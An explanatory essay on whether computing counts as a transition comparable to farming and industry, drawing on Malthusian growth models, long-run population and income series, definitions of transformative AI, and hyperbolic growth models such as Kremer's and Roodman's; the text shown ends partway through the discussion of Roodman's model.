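# The Digital Revolution and the Long Run of Technological Change: Is It a Transition Like Farming and Industry?

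## What the three revolutions were

The Digital Revolution is the spread of digital electronics, computers and networks since the middle of the twentieth century. Historians and economists often compare it with two older changes. In the Neolithic Revolution, people who had lived by hunting and gathering took up farming. In the Industrial Revolution, machines and fossil fuels took over much of the work that muscle, wind, water and wood had done. Both changed how fast the human economy grew and how most people lived. We call a lasting change on that scale a transition. Whether the Digital Revolution is one depends partly on what happened in each case and partly on arithmetic about growth.

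### Farming

Farming began in several parts of the world. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, counts at least eleven regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals, breeding them into forms adapted to life with humans. The earliest domestic cereals are about 12,000 to 11,000 years old. Farmers in Mexico were turning a wild grass called teosinte into maize about 9,000 years ago, according to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*. Millets were changing under cultivation in northern China by 6,500 years ago, and rice in central China about 500 years later. These places differed in climate, landscape and culture, and *Unravelling domestication* concludes that no single cause explains domestication in all of them.

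The change was also very slow. People gathered and sowed wild cereals for centuries, perhaps millennia, before the plants changed. Farming reached Greece around 7000 BCE and parts of northwest Europe only around 4500 BCE. It spread at roughly a kilometre a year, or about forty kilometres over a farmer's forty working years.

Farmers lived in larger groups than foragers. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, which combines the ages of skeletons in cemeteries with radiocarbon dates, estimates that farming sites held two to eight times as many people. It also finds that the early population booms ended in collapses across the continent. Settled people could store grain and accumulate property, and permanent leaders and slavery became more common. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky guesses that the average person's life got worse, because he finds these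 losses but no clear early gain in child survival or height to offset them. He calls the evidence thin and says he could easily change his mind.

Skeletal evidence mostly supports him on health, which often declined, but not everywhere. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found people got shorter in 14 separate analyses across several continents, though height held steady or rose in some regions. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* likewise describes disease and diet changing sharply in some places and hardly at all in others.

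### Growth rates and doubling times

How fast did the numbers grow? Karnofsky cites a historical data set that has about 4 million people alive in 10,000 BCE and about 10 million by 7,000 BCE. To turn two head counts into a yearly growth rate, divide the natural logarithm of their ratio by the years between them:

r = ln(N_t / N_0) / t

The growth rate here is ln(2.5) divided by 3,000, or about 0.03% a year. The doubling time, the years a quantity takes to double at a constant rate, is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the rate, or about 2,300 years.

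The same division gives a doubling time of 693 years at 0.1% annual growth, roughly a pre-industrial pace. The doubling time falls to 23 years at 3%, roughly the world economy's current rate, and to 2.3 years at 30%, the threshold for what economists writing about AI call explosive growth. (The formula assumes continuous growth. An economy that adds 30% once a year doubles in about 2.6 years.) A twentyfold increase takes 3,000 years at 0.1%, a century at 3%, and a decade at 30%.

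The early farming world's growth rate of 0.03% a year was fast compared with the average over the species' earlier history. If ten thousand people were alive 300,000 years ago (an illustrative figure), the population grew by an average of about 0.002% a year to reach 4 million by 10,000 BCE. But some forager populations grew about as fast as the early farming world. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) collect archaeological estimates of about 0.04% a year over thousands of years, both for Australia and for Wyoming and Colorado. The beginning of farming is therefore hard to pick out as a sharp bend in the world's population curve.

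Their paper also reports that most of the forager groups anthropologists have counted grew by 1% to 3% a year, fast enough to turn a hundred people into billions in under two thousand years. Forager populations never grew that large, so many authors conclude that spurts of growth must have alternated with crashes. Tax records of Sámi hunting communities in northern Scandinavia show that pattern in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. War caused one crash, and complaints of scarce game accompanied others. Averages over millennia hide these swings because they track how many people the environment could feed, and they are a poor guide to how fast people could multiply when food was plentiful.

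### The Malthusian economy

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, gave the classic account of that ceiling in 1798. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put it into a short model with two assumptions: land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and people with higher incomes raise more surviving children.

Write A for the level of technique, X for land and L for the number of workers. Output per worker is then

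y = (AX / L)^α

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters to production. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ, so each adult raises γy/ρ of them. (Every child in the model has one parent.) Population holds steady when that number is exactly one, which happens when

y = ρ / γ

Technique does not appear in this expression. Suppose a better plough doubles A, and α is one half. Income per worker rises by 41%. Families then grow, each generation has less land per head, and income falls until the population has doubled. The society now has the better plough and twice the people, but the same standard of living as before. The reverse happens after a plague, when survivors have more land each and earn more until the population recovers.

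To test this, Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500. They used the time since a region took up farming as a proxy for its level of technology, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with about 1.1% higher population density in 1500. The estimated effects on income per person were about a tenth the size of those on density and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

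The finding on density is more secure than the one on income. Income figures for the period exist for far fewer countries, and most come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose numbers before 1870 contained a good deal of what Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, calls "guesstimation". If Maddison had assumed a Malthusian world when he filled the gaps, the test would be circular. Ashraf and Galor say he did not, and their results held up under checks designed to catch this problem, but noisy data can still hide a modest effect.

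The model matters here because it is why economists use population as a stand-in for output before about 1800. Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. It equals population multiplied by income per person, so its growth rate is very nearly the sum of theirs. If income per person hardly moved for millennia, output grew about as fast as population. Nobody recorded the gross world product of 3000 BCE, so any figure for it is a population estimate multiplied by an assumption about income.

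The substitution is much less safe for a single country over a few centuries. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that in pre-industrial England a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half its loss. Because population responded so weakly to income, incomes could stay well above their equilibrium level for generations.

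By one measure, British incomes rose before 1700. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per person grew 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700, slightly more than doubling over the period. Daily wages look flatter. In 1630, English wages and population were both back almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Broadberry explains the difference mainly by an increase in the number of days people worked each year.

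### Industry

The usual dates for the Industrial Revolution in Britain are about 1760 to 1830. Mechanised cotton spinning, cheaper iron and the steam engine belong to those decades. Muehlhauser points out in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* that the trends in worldwide measures shifted later, between roughly 1800 and 1880.

Coal mattered because a steam engine burning it could supply energy with hardly any land, the fixed factor that held incomes down in the Malthusian model. Firewood, fodder for horses and food for labourers all need land. With coal, α falls, so an extra worker depresses everyone else's income less than before. Bouscasse and colleagues infer the size of this shift from rents. After 1760 labour and capital grew very rapidly while land rents rose only modestly, which is consistent with production depending less and less on land.

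Output per person in Britain grew gradually during the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry estimates the rate at 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which implies a doubling time of about 144 years. Britain had grown faster before. The Economics Observatory, a British site where economists answer public questions, describes a boom between 1660 and 1710 with trend growth above 0.8% a year, but output per person then lost about a third of its gain. Growth in the industrial period differed in that it continued. Income per person across the world has risen about tenfold in two centuries, according to Ashraf and Galor, or a little over 1% a year, and total income has grown faster because population has also grown.

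To find the sources of such growth, economists first subtract the contribution of the inputs they can measure. Suppose output rises by 3% in a year, hours worked by 1% and capital (such as machines and buildings) by 3%, and suppose labour has a weight of two thirds in production and capital one third. The extra inputs account for about 1.7 points of the growth in output. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Bouscasse and colleagues call it "just a measure of our ignorance". It includes the effects of better techniques and better organisation, as well as all measurement errors.

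Their estimates for England show how much measured productivity growth depends on what economists subtract from output growth. They find no productivity growth between 1250 and 1590, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. On these estimates, productivity began to rise a century and a half before the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution, and the later acceleration was mild. When they leave out the declining importance of land, the same data produce a much larger break in 1810. A jump in measured productivity may therefore reflect more invention or something the economist left out. The same caution applies to computing, whose effect economists also look for in total factor productivity.

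### Computing

In 1947 John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented the transistor, a small piece of semiconductor that can amplify an electrical signal or switch it on and off. Digital computers consist largely of switches, and until then the switches had been vacuum tubes, which were bulky, hot and prone to fail. By the end of the 1950s transistors had made new tube computers uncompetitive. Manufacturers then learned to put many transistors on one chip, and in November 1971 Intel launched the 4004, by most accounts the first commercial microprocessor, which put the central part of a computer on a single chip.

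Personal computers started as kits for hobbyists in the 1970s and became mass-market goods in the 1980s. The internet opened to commerce in the 1990s. Smartphones, which combine a computer, a telephone and a permanent network connection, spread from the late 2000s. About sixty years passed between the first transistor and the smartphone. In that time, early farming would have advanced about sixty kilometres across Europe.

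That comparison slightly favours computing because it measures adoption. A technology can reach billions of people within a generation and leave the doubling time of the world economy about the same. Storing, copying, sending and calculating have indisputably become enormously cheaper, and people have reorganised office work, shopping, news and friendship around this change. How much of it has shown up in economic growth is contested.

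### What "revolution" can mean

Some of the disagreement about computing is about the word "revolution", which people use for at least four things of very different size. The smallest is an invention, such as the transistor or the steam engine. The next is a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, comes to be used across most of the economy and leads to further inventions. Steam power became one as engines spread from mine pumps to mills, ships and locomotives. The third is a technological revolution, a cluster of linked technologies that reshapes an economy over several decades, as steam, iron and railways did together. The largest is a transition, which permanently changes the growth of the world economy and the lives of most people. The case for industry as a transition rests on two centuries of events, most of which happened long after the first steam engines.

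These meanings are easy to confuse because the numbering overlaps. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) follows a common scheme in which steam is the first industrial revolution, electricity the second and information technology the third, with AI as a possible successor. Other writers also call computing the third revolution, but they count from farming. Ranking computing with the beginning of agriculture is a far larger claim than ranking it with electricity.

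There are three main answers. One is that computing is a third transition, already under way, because it has changed what people do with information as thoroughly as farming and industry changed food and energy. Someone who holds this view has to show a break in growth or in ordinary life that has already happened, or explain why the usual measures miss it. A second answer is that computing is a wave within the industrial era, a successor to railways and electricity and important in the way they were. On this view, we should expect growth at industrial rates.

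The third answer is that computing so far is the opening phase of a transition still to come. Its advocates expect that transition to come from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did, and they see the decades since 1947 as the time it took to build the machines. The flat growth record up to now provides little evidence for or against this position, so the argument has to rest on how growth has sped up in the past and how automating human work would affect growth.

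## Measuring the size of a transition

A period of technological change can count as large because a great deal changed during it or because the pace of change rose. The Digital Revolution does much better by the first standard than by the second, and a good part of the disagreement over whether it ranks with farming and industry comes from people using different standards.

### Six measures of human life

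In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to quantify how much the Industrial Revolution had changed human life. He wanted data series running from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, which ruled out many measures, including happiness and trust. He considers both basic to well-being, but nobody surveyed them until recently. He ended up with six measures.

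He measured health by life expectancy at birth, because it combines the effects of hunger, disease, accidents and war. He measured income by world GDP per person, using figures from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). The third measure is the share of people in extreme poverty, living on less than a dollar a day after adjusting for the cost of living. The fourth is energy capture, which is all the food, fuel and raw materials a person uses in a day, in kilocalories. He took this series from the historian Ian Morris, whose *Social Development* (2010) explains the method.

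The fifth measure, also from Morris, is a score for war-making capacity. Muehlhauser used it as a stand-in for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to bomb the far side of the world within hours can also fly people and goods there. The last measure is the share of people living in democracies.

All six lines turn sharply soon after 1800. Life expectancy had varied by perhaps 5 years before industry, but by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. By comparison, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. De Long's estimate of GDP per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Nothing else in recorded history moved the lines nearly as much. Muehlhauser estimates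 that the Black Death killed almost 10% of the world's people, yet it had no lasting effect on the path of any of the six lines.

The early part of the chart is based on less data than it appears to be. For life expectancy, Muehlhauser drew a slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years, roughly where historians' scattered estimates fall. The poverty data begin in 1820, and he assumed that nearly everyone was poor before then. His democracy data begin in 1800, when 0.69% of people lived in a democracy, and he entered zero for every earlier year. Morris did estimate his two series date by date, but only for the most developed regions of East and West.

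De Long's early income figures are calculated too. He noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when income was higher, with each extra percentage point of yearly growth corresponding to about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that this relationship also held in earlier times and used it to estimate income from population growth. A medieval slump in this income series therefore reflects a slump in population growth. De Long also printed an alternative series, in which income stays at 115 until 1500.

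These weaknesses probably don't change Muehlhauser's main finding much, since no plausible revision would give the medieval world a life expectancy of 65. The weaknesses matter more for the claim that everything changed together. Muehlhauser thought the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, and started to estimate it. He changed his mind more than once about whether that curve would bend around 1800 like the others, and ran out of time before settling the question.

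### Amount and pace

What do these series imply about computing? Income is the easiest to examine, because De Long's table has figures for many dates. Here they are as average yearly growth in world GDP per person:

| Period | De Long's preferred series | Without his adjustment for new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1800 | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 1800–1900 | 1.25% | 0.56% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.74% | 1.05% |
| 1950–1975 | 3.31% | 2.62% |
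| 1975–2000 | 2.26% | 1.57% |

The adjustment addresses a gap in ordinary GDP statistics, which value past production at recent prices and leave out the benefit of having new kinds of goods. De Long remarks that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his income but lose the right to buy anything invented after 1800. He estimated that three quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist then, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by four, a step he calls "somewhat arbitrary" in spirit. This raises the measured growth in income over the two centuries from about eightfold (722 to 6,103) to more than thirtyfold.

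The gap between the two columns is the same 0.69 points in every period after 1800, so De Long must have spread the fourfold gain evenly over two hundred years. The adjustment for new goods is therefore as large in the decade of the telegraph as in the decade of the web. Computing has produced a great many new goods, which an adjustment of this kind ought to reflect, but this series cannot show whether they came in an unusual burst.

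The computer age looks enormous when measured by the amount of economic change. About 92% of the dollar rise in income between 1800 and 2000 came after 1900, and about 45% came after 1975, four years after the microprocessor was introduced. Total world output grew 2.8-fold between 1750 and 1850 and tenfold between 1950 and 2000. Someone who defines a transition by how much the economy grew during it could conclude that computing has already surpassed the Industrial Revolution.

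Income grew fastest between 1950 and 1975, when computers were few and expensive, and more slowly over the next 25 years, as they spread to offices and homes. The dollar gains after 1975 are large mainly because the economy was already large. Growth rates show no second upturn like the one after 1800. The slowdown does not show that computing did little, however, since growth might have fallen further without it.

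A curve of income or life expectancy also can't show how much each technology contributed, because steam, electricity, medicine and computing overlapped in time and the curve records their combined effect along with everything else that happened. World life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, so most of that gain, like most of the gain in income, came in the twentieth century. Vaccines, antibiotics and clean water are far more plausible causes of the gain in life expectancy than computers. Muehlhauser calls it "quite plausibly wrong" even to treat the Industrial Revolution as the main cause of his six bends. To measure what computing contributed, an economist has to estimate how the world would have grown without it.

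The series also stop in 2000, before the smartphone. Newer data exist, but the choice is limited. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found that only two long-run series for the world economy, De Long's and the Maddison Project's, come close to good practice. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) joins the Maddison figures to World Bank data and expresses them in 2021 prices. The choice of prices affects how rich past societies look relative to one another. The economic historian Jutta Bolt explains that the original Maddison series relied on a single comparison of price levels in 1990, and that later comparisons are arguably better.

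### An index of information technology

Muehlhauser could have used a measure more favourable to computing, Morris's scores for information technology. They are one of four parts of Morris's index of social development, his term for a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. The other parts are energy capture, war-making capacity and organisation, which he measures by the size of the largest city. No part can score above 250. Muehlhauser considered the information technology scores but judged them a poorer guide than the war-making scores to how much a society's knowledge empowered it.

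Morris gives these scores for the leading region of the West, which he places in the Middle East for most of the past and in North America by 2000:

| | 10,000 BCE | 1 CE | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 5.45 | 33.78 | 41.41 | 100.25 | 250 |
| Organisation | 0 | 9.36 | 8.43 | 61.80 | 156.37 |
| War-making capacity | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 250 |
| Information technology | 0 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 3.19 | 250 |

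Morris's score for information technology rose 78-fold in the twentieth century, while energy capture rose two and a half times. This is much weaker evidence for ranking the computer age with the great transitions than it appears, because of how Morris built the score.

He starts with literacy and numeracy. Each 1% of men with full skills earns half a point, and men with partial skills earn less. He then estimates how women's skills compared with men's and adds their points. For 2000 he treats everyone as fully skilled, which gives 100 points. Finally, he multiplies the total by a number for the speed and reach of the available technology: 0.01 before electricity, 0.05 for the telegraph and telephone systems of 1900, and 2.5 for the electronic media of 2000. The final score for 2000 is therefore 250.

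The 1900 score implies about 64 points for skills, so better schooling accounts for a factor of about 1.6 in the twentieth-century rise. The step from 0.05 to 2.5 accounts for the remaining factor of 50. Morris knew of no earlier attempt to estimate that factor, and describes 50 as his own sense of the specialist literature. The index's measure of the computer age is therefore almost entirely one historian's informed guess. That guess also covers television and telephones, and because the index has no score between 1900 and 2000, we cannot tell when the jump came.

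Morris avoided a more mechanical method because it would give results he calls ridiculous. In the version of Moore's Law he uses, the cost-effectiveness of storing and retrieving information has doubled every 18 months since 1950. Applied to the index, this would make the score for 2000 more than a billion times the score for 1950, and information technology at the time of the first moon landing would be too primitive to register. A billionfold fall in the cost of a calculation does not make a society a billion times better at getting things done, so someone has to judge how large the improvement is.

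Morris admits that his scores "are bound to be wrong" and asks only whether the errors are large enough to change the overall shape of history. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz, reviewing the book for which Morris built the index, found the book unpersuasive on most of its key points. Large errors would hardly affect the comparison between 1 CE and 1900 CE, but they matter a great deal for how computing ranks, because so much of that ranking depends on one multiplier.

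### Farming on the same scales

A good scale should give both farming and industry high scores, since they are the two changes everyone accepts as transitions. Muehlhauser left farming out because it happened before written records, but the available figures suggest it would have scored poorly on most of his six measures.

De Long estimates that income per person rose from 93 in 10,000 BCE to 109 in the year 1, a gain of 17% in ten thousand years. His method assumes a Malthusian world, so it could hardly have produced a large gain. Nearly everyone remained extremely poor, and health often got worse. By Muehlhauser's accounting, nobody lived in a democracy. Morris's war-making score was still only 0.12 by the time of the Roman Empire.

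Energy capture is the exception, rising about sixfold in the table between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and about sixfold again between 1800 and 2000. By this measure, farming and the societies that grew out of it changed human life as much as industry did, but fifty times more slowly. Total output shows a similar pattern. Over the same ten thousand years, world population grew from 4 million to 170 million, and De Long's estimate of world output grew fiftyfold.

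Farming is one of the two model cases of a transition, but it would not count as one if the test were whether ordinary people became healthier, richer or freer. Farming and industry both count if the test is whether humanity as a whole began to expand faster, though this test ignores whether anyone was better off. Computing has the opposite profile to farming. It has improved many people's daily lives in ways they would hate to give up, but it has not visibly made the world economy grow faster.

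### Defining transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the ones to farming or industry. Karnofsky was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, and the piece gave the background to its plan to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. The definition doesn't require a system to think like a person, so one that was superhuman at a few important kinds of science and poor at everything else could qualify.

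Many readers took him to mean something much smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a far more modest change. Muehlhauser plotted his six curves on one chart and marked the major events of recorded history, including the second and third industrial revolutions. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the change that followed any other event. Computing is the third industrial revolution, so on Muehlhauser's reading it falls well short of the standard.

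Karnofsky also gave a longer definition, which any one of three developments would satisfy. The first is AI that can do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing another technology that then drives a transition. The second is AI that can do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. The third is a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of a transition.

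The first and third of these conditions depend on what "transition" means. Only the condition about jobs and wages can be checked without first deciding that, and it concerns what AI could do rather than what happens to the world as a result. Karnofsky himself calls the longer definition "far from precise".

This makes it hard to settle a bet on whether transformative AI will arrive by 2060. Suppose that by then the world economy is growing at 6% a year, AI does half of today's office work, and life expectancy is 85. Reasonable judges who knew all this could still disagree about whether the change was comparable to the Industrial Revolution. They could even disagree about the past, since output grew far more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1750 and 1850, and software had some part in that. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but two people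 can accept that estimate and have different events in mind.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, offered a firmer test in her 2020 report on forecasting AI. She counted software as transformative if using it wherever it was profitable would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20% to 30% a year. Computing fails this test, since the world economy still grows at about 3% a year. Industry would also have failed it for a long time. On De Long's figures, growth in total world output tripled from about 0.6% a year in the eighteenth century to 1.8% in the nineteenth. Industry passes comfortably only when the growth it brought is compared with the much slower growth of the more distant past.

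A growth threshold can also miss changes that matter. If the world economy grew by 1% a year for the next 150 years, it would reach about four and a half times its current size, and AI systems might by then be making most of the important decisions. Many people who worry about AI fear that outcome, but Cotra's test would not count it. Her threshold is easier to check than Karnofsky's comparison because it measures only growth.

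### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found Karnofsky's short definition and three similar ones ambiguous, and proposed splitting the idea into levels. They count a change as transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however determined, knowledgeable and well funded. Their example is electricity, which hospitals and trade depend on so heavily that abolishing it would probably kill people on a catastrophic scale. They then distinguish irreversible changes by breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and extremity (how large the changes are for their time).

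"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes three levels of technological change. A narrowly transformative technology irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. A transformative technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, changes most important aspects of life, and one sign of this is a rise in productivity across the economy. A radically transformative technology does the same but is extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress, as farming and industry did. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for the radical level, but in this paper the term includes AI that only matches the impact of electricity.

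Computing easily meets the first two criteria. Banks, airlines and hospitals could no more give up computers than electricity, and few parts of life remain unaffected. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list the computer and the internet among the general-purpose technologies, which puts computing at the middle level, although economists still argue about how large its productivity gains have been. Computing falls short of the top level on extremity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use De Long's GDP figures and Morris's war-making scores as evidence for that criterion, and neither series has a break that anyone can attribute to computing.

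This comparison may be unfair to computing, because it sets a young technology against the whole industrial era. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that radical transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies rather than from any single invention. By 1850, ninety years after the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution, De Long's estimate of world income per person, leaving out the allowance for new goods, had risen by just 9% since 1800, no faster than in the previous fifty years. Life expectancy had begun to climb in only a few countries. A careful observer using the three levels in 1850 would have wrongly put industry in the middle, where computing is now.

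The first transistor will be ninety years old in 2037, so computing's place on the scale could still change. But one could say the same of any broad technology whose effects have not yet appeared in the figures. Electricity has been in use for well over a century, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still put it at the middle level.

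## Growth as one accelerating process

Some researchers think the world economy has followed a single process since at least 10,000 BCE, in which growth speeds up because the economy gets bigger. In their view, the farming and industrial revolutions were parts of that process. If they are right, neither was a transition in the sense of a break with earlier growth, so it makes little sense to ask whether computing is a third.

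### More people, more ideas

The process begins in the Malthusian economy, where better techniques end up feeding more people instead of making each person richer. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, added the assumption that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size. A population twice as large then produces twice as many inventions.

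Inventions matter so much here because they are what economists call nonrival. Any number of farmers can use the idea of the plough at the same time, unlike a particular ox, and the idea takes no more work to invent for ten million people than for ten. So new ideas raise output, the extra output feeds more children, and the larger population has ideas faster.

With A for technique, L for population and α for the weight of land, as before, output per person on a fixed amount of land is

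y = A / L^α

Since y always returns to its subsistence level, L^α has to rise in proportion to A. Population therefore grows 1/α times as fast as technique. (If α is one third, a 1% improvement in technique eventually supports 3% more people.) Technique grows at the rate r·L, where r measures how inventive the average person is. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of population = (r / α) · L

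A population that has doubled grows twice as fast as it did before.

This prediction applies to the whole world, or to any group of places that learn from one another. It doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was much richer, because Belgians could use techniques that people elsewhere had invented.

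The loop also accelerates growth if inventing gets harder. The economist Charles Jones argued that inventing probably does get harder, since the easy discoveries come first. Kremer worked out an extreme case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Population growth then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so it still accelerates, but less sharply.

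### Why the curve reaches infinity

All these versions have the same form. Let Y be the size of the economy (or of the population), and let its growth rate be

g = s · Y^B

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth never changes and the economy expands exponentially. Kremer's simple model has B = 1. Whenever B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

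To see why, suppose Y is growing at the rate g. Then Y^B grows at the rate B·g, and so does g itself, since it is only Y^B times a constant. In calculus notation, dg/dt = B·g². It is easier to follow the reciprocal, 1/g, because its rate of change is −(1/g²) · B·g², which is simply −B. The reciprocal falls by the same amount every year:

1/g(t) = 1/g(0) − B·t

When it hits zero, growth is infinite. That takes 1 / (B·g(0)) years.

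Take an economy growing at 3% a year, as the world's roughly is. Its reciprocal is 33.3. If B is 0.55, that number falls by 0.55 a year and runs out after about 61 years. If B is 1, it runs out after about 33. Growth along the way looks like this:

| Years from the start | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 3% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 3% | 5.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 3% | 17% | (curve has ended) |
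| 60 | 3% | 300% | (curve has ended) |

In the middle column, growth is still below 6% after thirty years, which people at the time might well take for a long boom. It reaches 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, after about 55 years, only six years before the formula makes the economy infinitely large. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some earlier point, but the arithmetic doesn't show when.

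### Fitting the curve to population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They found a B of about 1, and their curve reached infinity in late 2026. They gave the date as Friday 13 November, evidently as a joke.

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that world population was still ahead of the forecast curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. An early lead had kept population above the curve, even though its growth rate had been too low for about twenty years. The curve required growth of 1.9% a year in 1975, roughly the actual rate, and 2.7% by 1990, when the actual rate was about 1.8%. For 2019 the formula gives about 23 billion people, but the true number was about 7.7 billion.

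Kremer used a much longer record, running from a million years BCE to 1990. A few rows from his table show the pattern:

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until his next date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
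| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Population size and growth rose together, with interruptions, until the second half of the twentieth century. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) used a regression to find the value of B that best explained growth in each interval from the population at the start of that interval. For the years up to 1960, the result was 1.22.

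I would not lean hard on that number, and neither should a forecaster.

 

Between 1700 and 1960, population grew fivefold and its growth rate rose sixfold, so the two were nearly proportional. But between 5000 BCE and 1700, population grew more than a hundredfold while its growth rate rose only tenfold. The value of B depends on which centuries get the most weight, and the early figures are very uncertain. Kremer's source puts the population at 5 million in 5000 BCE. The data set Karnofsky cites puts it at 10 million in 7000 BCE, which implies that early farming populations grew nearly seven times as fast as in Kremer's source.

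Kremer's other test, which doesn't need population figures for every century, treats the end of the last Ice Age as a natural experiment. According to Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, he chose it because it separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia about 12,000 years ago. It also cut off Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the largest of these regions should have had the most advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them.

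The regions did rank in that order in 1500, according to a description by Kremer that Collins quotes in *More people, more ideas*. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles. On Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the rising sea cut the island off.

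By chance alone, five places would fall into the right order once in 120 tries. But a larger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could put it ahead even if the number of inventors made no difference. Later studies of other places give mixed results. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* finds simpler technology on islands with fewer people, but reports that two earlier studies of continental populations found no such link. It argues that those studies were not fair tests, because nobody knew how much contact the groups had with their neighbours.

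### Roodman's model of a random history

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to fit the curve to output instead of population because he thought output better reflected a society's capacity to innovate. He multiplied population estimates by income per person, starting with 4 million people living on $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. That gives a gross world product of $1.6 billion for that year, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. He published his paper in 2020, and the version he posted in May 2026 still uses data up to 2019.

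Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the same work, explains why output should accelerate too. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, tripling each input from 2 to 6 and raising output ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have grown from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

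The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. The model produces steady growth because of this assumption. Solow had little patience with the alternative and joked about theories in which output will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

Earlier researchers had mostly fitted smooth curves, but history is full of plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman's model adds a random shock at every moment:

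growth = s·Y^B + δ + shock

The constant δ allows for steady decay, such as the loss of knowledge. The shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories from any starting point, including some in which the wheel is invented a thousand years earlier. Roodman chose the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that made the actual record most probable, calculating the probability of each observation given the one before it.

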